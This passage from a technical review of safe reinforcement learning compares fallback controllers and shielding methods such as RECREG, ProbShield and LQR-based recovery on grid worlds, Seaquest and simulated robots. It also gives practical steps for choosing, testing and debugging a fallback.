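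where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of failure from $s'$. In the corridor, the agent can plan the whole crossing within its 5%. On the ice, the sliding state has $\beta=1$, so the agent pays for a possible slide at the step that might start it, and it can take only five such steps.

The best ProbShield policy comes arbitrarily close to the highest return of any policy within the total risk limit, if the bound $\beta$ is tight enough. ProbShield's lower returns in the table must therefore come mostly from training. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute them to the action space, which grows with the number of possible next states. But they trained ProbShield with PPO and a neural network, and RECREG with tabular Q-learning, so the learning algorithm may account for some of the difference.

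In MediaStreaming, each fast fill has a cost of 1, so RECREG filled fast about 21 times per episode and ProbShield about 26 times. A further problem with this comparison is that ProbShield may have had a stricter risk limit than the target of 0.04, because the settings list only one initial limit for it, 0.01. If that limit applied here, ProbShield was allowed only a quarter of the risk the target allows, which would fit its measured safety of 0.990. RECREG's measured safety was 0.951 ± 0.009. Its shortfall from 0.96 could be due to chance or to the way RECREG subtracts risk.

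### Seaquest and simulated robots

For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the table with a learned world model called DreamerV3. The program simulates 512 possible futures with this model before each decision. They tested it on Seaquest with two safety rules and five seeds each:

| Method | Return, first rule | Violations per 10,000 steps | Return, 30-step rule | Violations per 10,000 steps |
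|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without protection | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| Earlier shielding method (AMBS) | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

RECREG had the highest return under both rules but never the lowest rate of violations. A good player rarely breaks the first rule (about oxygen, enemy hits and divers), so the unprotected agent did nearly as well. The 30-step rule is a better test, and RECREG reduced violations of it by 86%.

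These experiments have no guarantee. The threshold was 0.01 at every step, and a Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so the thresholds can add up to 270. On three simulated driving tasks with camera images, RECREG reduced violations by a factor of 9 to 23 compared with the unprotected agent, but its return was 22% to 62% lower.

Small discrete environments are useful for finding mistakes in an algorithm, because a researcher can calculate the true risk of every action and compare it with the learned estimate. They also allow comparisons like the one on MiniPacman, where only the knowledge of the dynamics changes. However, a grid world has no sensor noise, no delay between decision and movement, and no states outside the table. Good results there are a reason to try a method on a robot, but they provide hardly any evidence about how often the robot would fail.

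### The designs side by side

The table treats the two kinds of hybrid separately, because one learns the dynamics and the other learns how to reach the safe set.

| | Value iteration | LQR | Learning from costs | Linear fallback, learned dynamics | Certified controller, learned approach policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the dynamics | All transition probabilities, or ranges for them | Local linear model and a bound on its error | None beforehand | Enough to design the linear fallback | Accurate simulator |
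| Other inputs | Failure states | Equilibrium, input limits, largest disturbance | Failure signal and examples of failures | Safe set, bounds on disturbances, sensor noise | Safe set and its controller |
| When safety begins | First step | First step, from a recoverable state | Once the critic is accurate | Once the learned model is calibrated | First step, from a recoverable state |
| Kind of guarantee | Lowest possible failure probability, or worst case | Worst case within the error bound | Usually only a statistical estimate | Failure probability, if the model's uncertainty is right | No violations, if the simulator is exact |
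| Feasible dimension | 5 or 6 for a grid | 100 for linear systems, far fewer for most others | Thousands (camera images) | About 20 | 10 in tests so far |
| Cost before operation | Seconds for a small table, days for a large grid | Seconds for the gain, more for the safe set | Collecting failures, then training | Design of the fallback, some initial data | 14 to 40 minutes of training in tests |
| Cost per decision | Looking up a table | Simulating one recovery | Evaluating a network | Seconds with 1,000 examples | Under a millisecond in tests |

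### A procedure for choosing

A designer can go through the following steps and stop at the first fallback that is good enough for the task:

1. Look for a manoeuvre that clearly works, such as braking. If there is one, write it by hand and calculate only where it has to start.
2. If the states fit into a table and the transition probabilities are known, use value iteration. If they are known only roughly, use ranges.
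3. If the system has an equilibrium and a local model with a known error, design a linear controller and a safe set around the equilibrium. Test each proposed action by simulating the recovery.
4. Compare the recoverable states with those that the task requires. If important ones are missing, learn an approach policy if the model is good there, or learn the dynamics if it is not.
5. If there is no model, decide where the examples of failure will come from before any training starts. If the machine cannot afford failures and nobody has a simulator or recordings, don't train it without a person in control.

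BridgeCrossing is a grid world with 400 cells, five actions and known transitions. In 4% of moves, the environment ignores the chosen action and picks another at random. Value iteration solves this almost instantly, so the designer mainly has to decide how to divide the allowed risk among the steps. Dividing a total risk of 0.05 equally over 400 steps allows 0.000125 per step, but an agent beside a lava cell has about a 0.01 chance of slipping into it. Equal thresholds therefore block every route along the lava. They are the simplest choice if there is another route. Otherwise, the designer can reserve larger thresholds for a few steps or use ProbShield.

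**A cart-pole with a rough model.** Suppose the designer knows the masses and the pole's length to within 10%. She calculates the LQR gain for the middle of this range, but the safe set has to hold for the whole range and for the strongest expected push. The switching rule also has to simulate recoveries over the whole range, because testing only the middle values would accept actions from which a longer or heavier pole could not recover. If the task requires the cart to travel, the fallback should balance the pole near the cart's current position instead of driving the cart back to the middle of the track.

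Goodall's Gaussian process method would suit this case well in theory, but its predictions are too slow to control a real pole. The designer can still use the data between runs to narrow the 10% range.

Suppose a camera-driven robot arm has to pull objects out of a pile. No equation predicts how the pile will move, so the fallback has to learn from costs. The designer first limits the arm's speed and force so that most failures do little damage. She then provokes failures on purpose, trains the safety critic and the fallback on recordings of them, and keeps those recordings in the training data permanently. If the critic's estimate is uncertain, the robot stops and calls a person.

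Before the robot works alone, she freezes all the learned parts and counts failures over a series of test episodes. If none of 300 episodes fails, she can claim a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. She needs about 474 episodes in total to make the same claim if one fails. The claim applies only to piles like those in the test.

### How to test a fallback

The first test runs the fallback without the task policy. The tester starts the system in many permitted states and records whether the fallback brings it to the safe set in time without a violation. Most random states are easy, so the sample should also include states near the constraints and states in which the task policy has triggered an intervention. Some runs should start inside the safe set and last much longer than the recovery horizon, because the design relies on the fallback keeping the system in that set.

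The share of states from which the fallback succeeds measures the size of the recoverable region. If the system has few dimensions, the tester can compare this region with the largest possible one, called the viability kernel. Kim and colleagues do this for a simulated robot with four state variables, calculating the kernel by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They start the robot from a grid of positions at a fixed velocity and map where each safety filter keeps it safe and where the filter does not override the task policy.

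The tester should also compare the switching rule's predictions with what happens. Suppose the fallback recovers from 6,000 of 10,000 sampled states. The rule classifies only 4,500 states as recoverable, and the fallback fails from 9 of them. Those 9 mistakes are dangerous, whereas missing 1,509 recoverable states only reduces performance, and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish the two kinds of error.

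Next, the tester repeats these runs with different dynamics, such as weaker brakes, a heavier load, delayed measurements or more sensor noise. She increases each change until the first failure and compares that point with the error the designer allowed for.

During training, the program should log each intervention with its time, duration, the state, the proposed action and the reason for rejecting it. The reason matters because a predicted path that violates a constraint needs a different remedy from one that fails to reach the safe set in time. Duration matters because 100 interventions of one step each suggest chattering, while one of 100 steps may be an ordinary recovery.

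The tester has to count violations from the machine's first movement, including any during random actions used to collect initial data. RECREG's tabular averages cover only the last 100 episodes, so they omit violations from earlier in training. After training, the tester freezes the policies and measures safety again, once with the fallback and once without it (in simulation, if a failure would be expensive). She should also measure the return of the fallback acting alone, because a protected agent whose return is no higher has learned nothing useful.

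### What bad results mean

**The fallback intervenes constantly.** The tester can return to states where the rule rejected an action, take that action, and then run the fallback. If the fallback usually recovers, the rule is too cautious. Its thresholds may be too small, its model may be too uncertain, or its critic may be estimating the risk of the combined policy instead of the fallback's. If the fallback usually fails, its recoverable region is too small, and it needs a better approach policy or a larger safe set. Lengthening the recovery horizon is an easy first fix, but it makes each decision slower. More training is unlikely to help if the task policy never gets control, as happened with the one-legged robot that only stood.

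Needless interventions can occur even when the rule and the fallback both work as designed. Kim and colleagues attribute the needless lane changes on the motorway to "safety evaluation on backup". Searching for a later time to switch to the fallback can remove such interventions.

**The fallback never intervenes.** This is the desired result if the task policy has learned to stay safe, but a broken switching rule can produce the same log. The tester can check the rule by giving it actions that are certainly dangerous, such as accelerating towards a wall just before the last possible braking point. If the rule accepts them, the likely causes are an optimistic model, a threshold that is too high, or a simulation that checks for collisions without requiring the system to end in the safe set.

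**If violations occur early in training**, the learned model or critic is probably not accurate yet. Gaussian process models, for example, led to constraint violations before they were calibrated. Training can start from recorded data, with the agent inside the safe set and with wider margins, which the designer can relax once predictions match what happens. If violations occur even though the dynamics are supposedly known, the tester should check whether the agent or the fallback was in control. A violation shortly after an accepted action indicates that the rule for accepting actions failed to detect the danger. A violation after a long intervention suggests that the fallback is weak or that the real system differs from the model.

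**The agent makes no progress on its task.** With a simulator, the tester can look for the cause by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and training again. In MiniPacman, the model-based agent almost never got the food, but the exact mode, which uses the true dynamics, reached a return of 0.995 with the same safety target. The target therefore didn't prevent the agent from completing the task, and the first thing to improve would be the estimates of the dynamics.

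If the agent still gets stuck when tested with the true dynamics, the task may require it to enter states from which the fallback cannot recover, in which case the designer has to extend the fallback or change the task. If the fallback can recover from the required states, the tester should check how the agent records interventions, especially if rewards can be negative.
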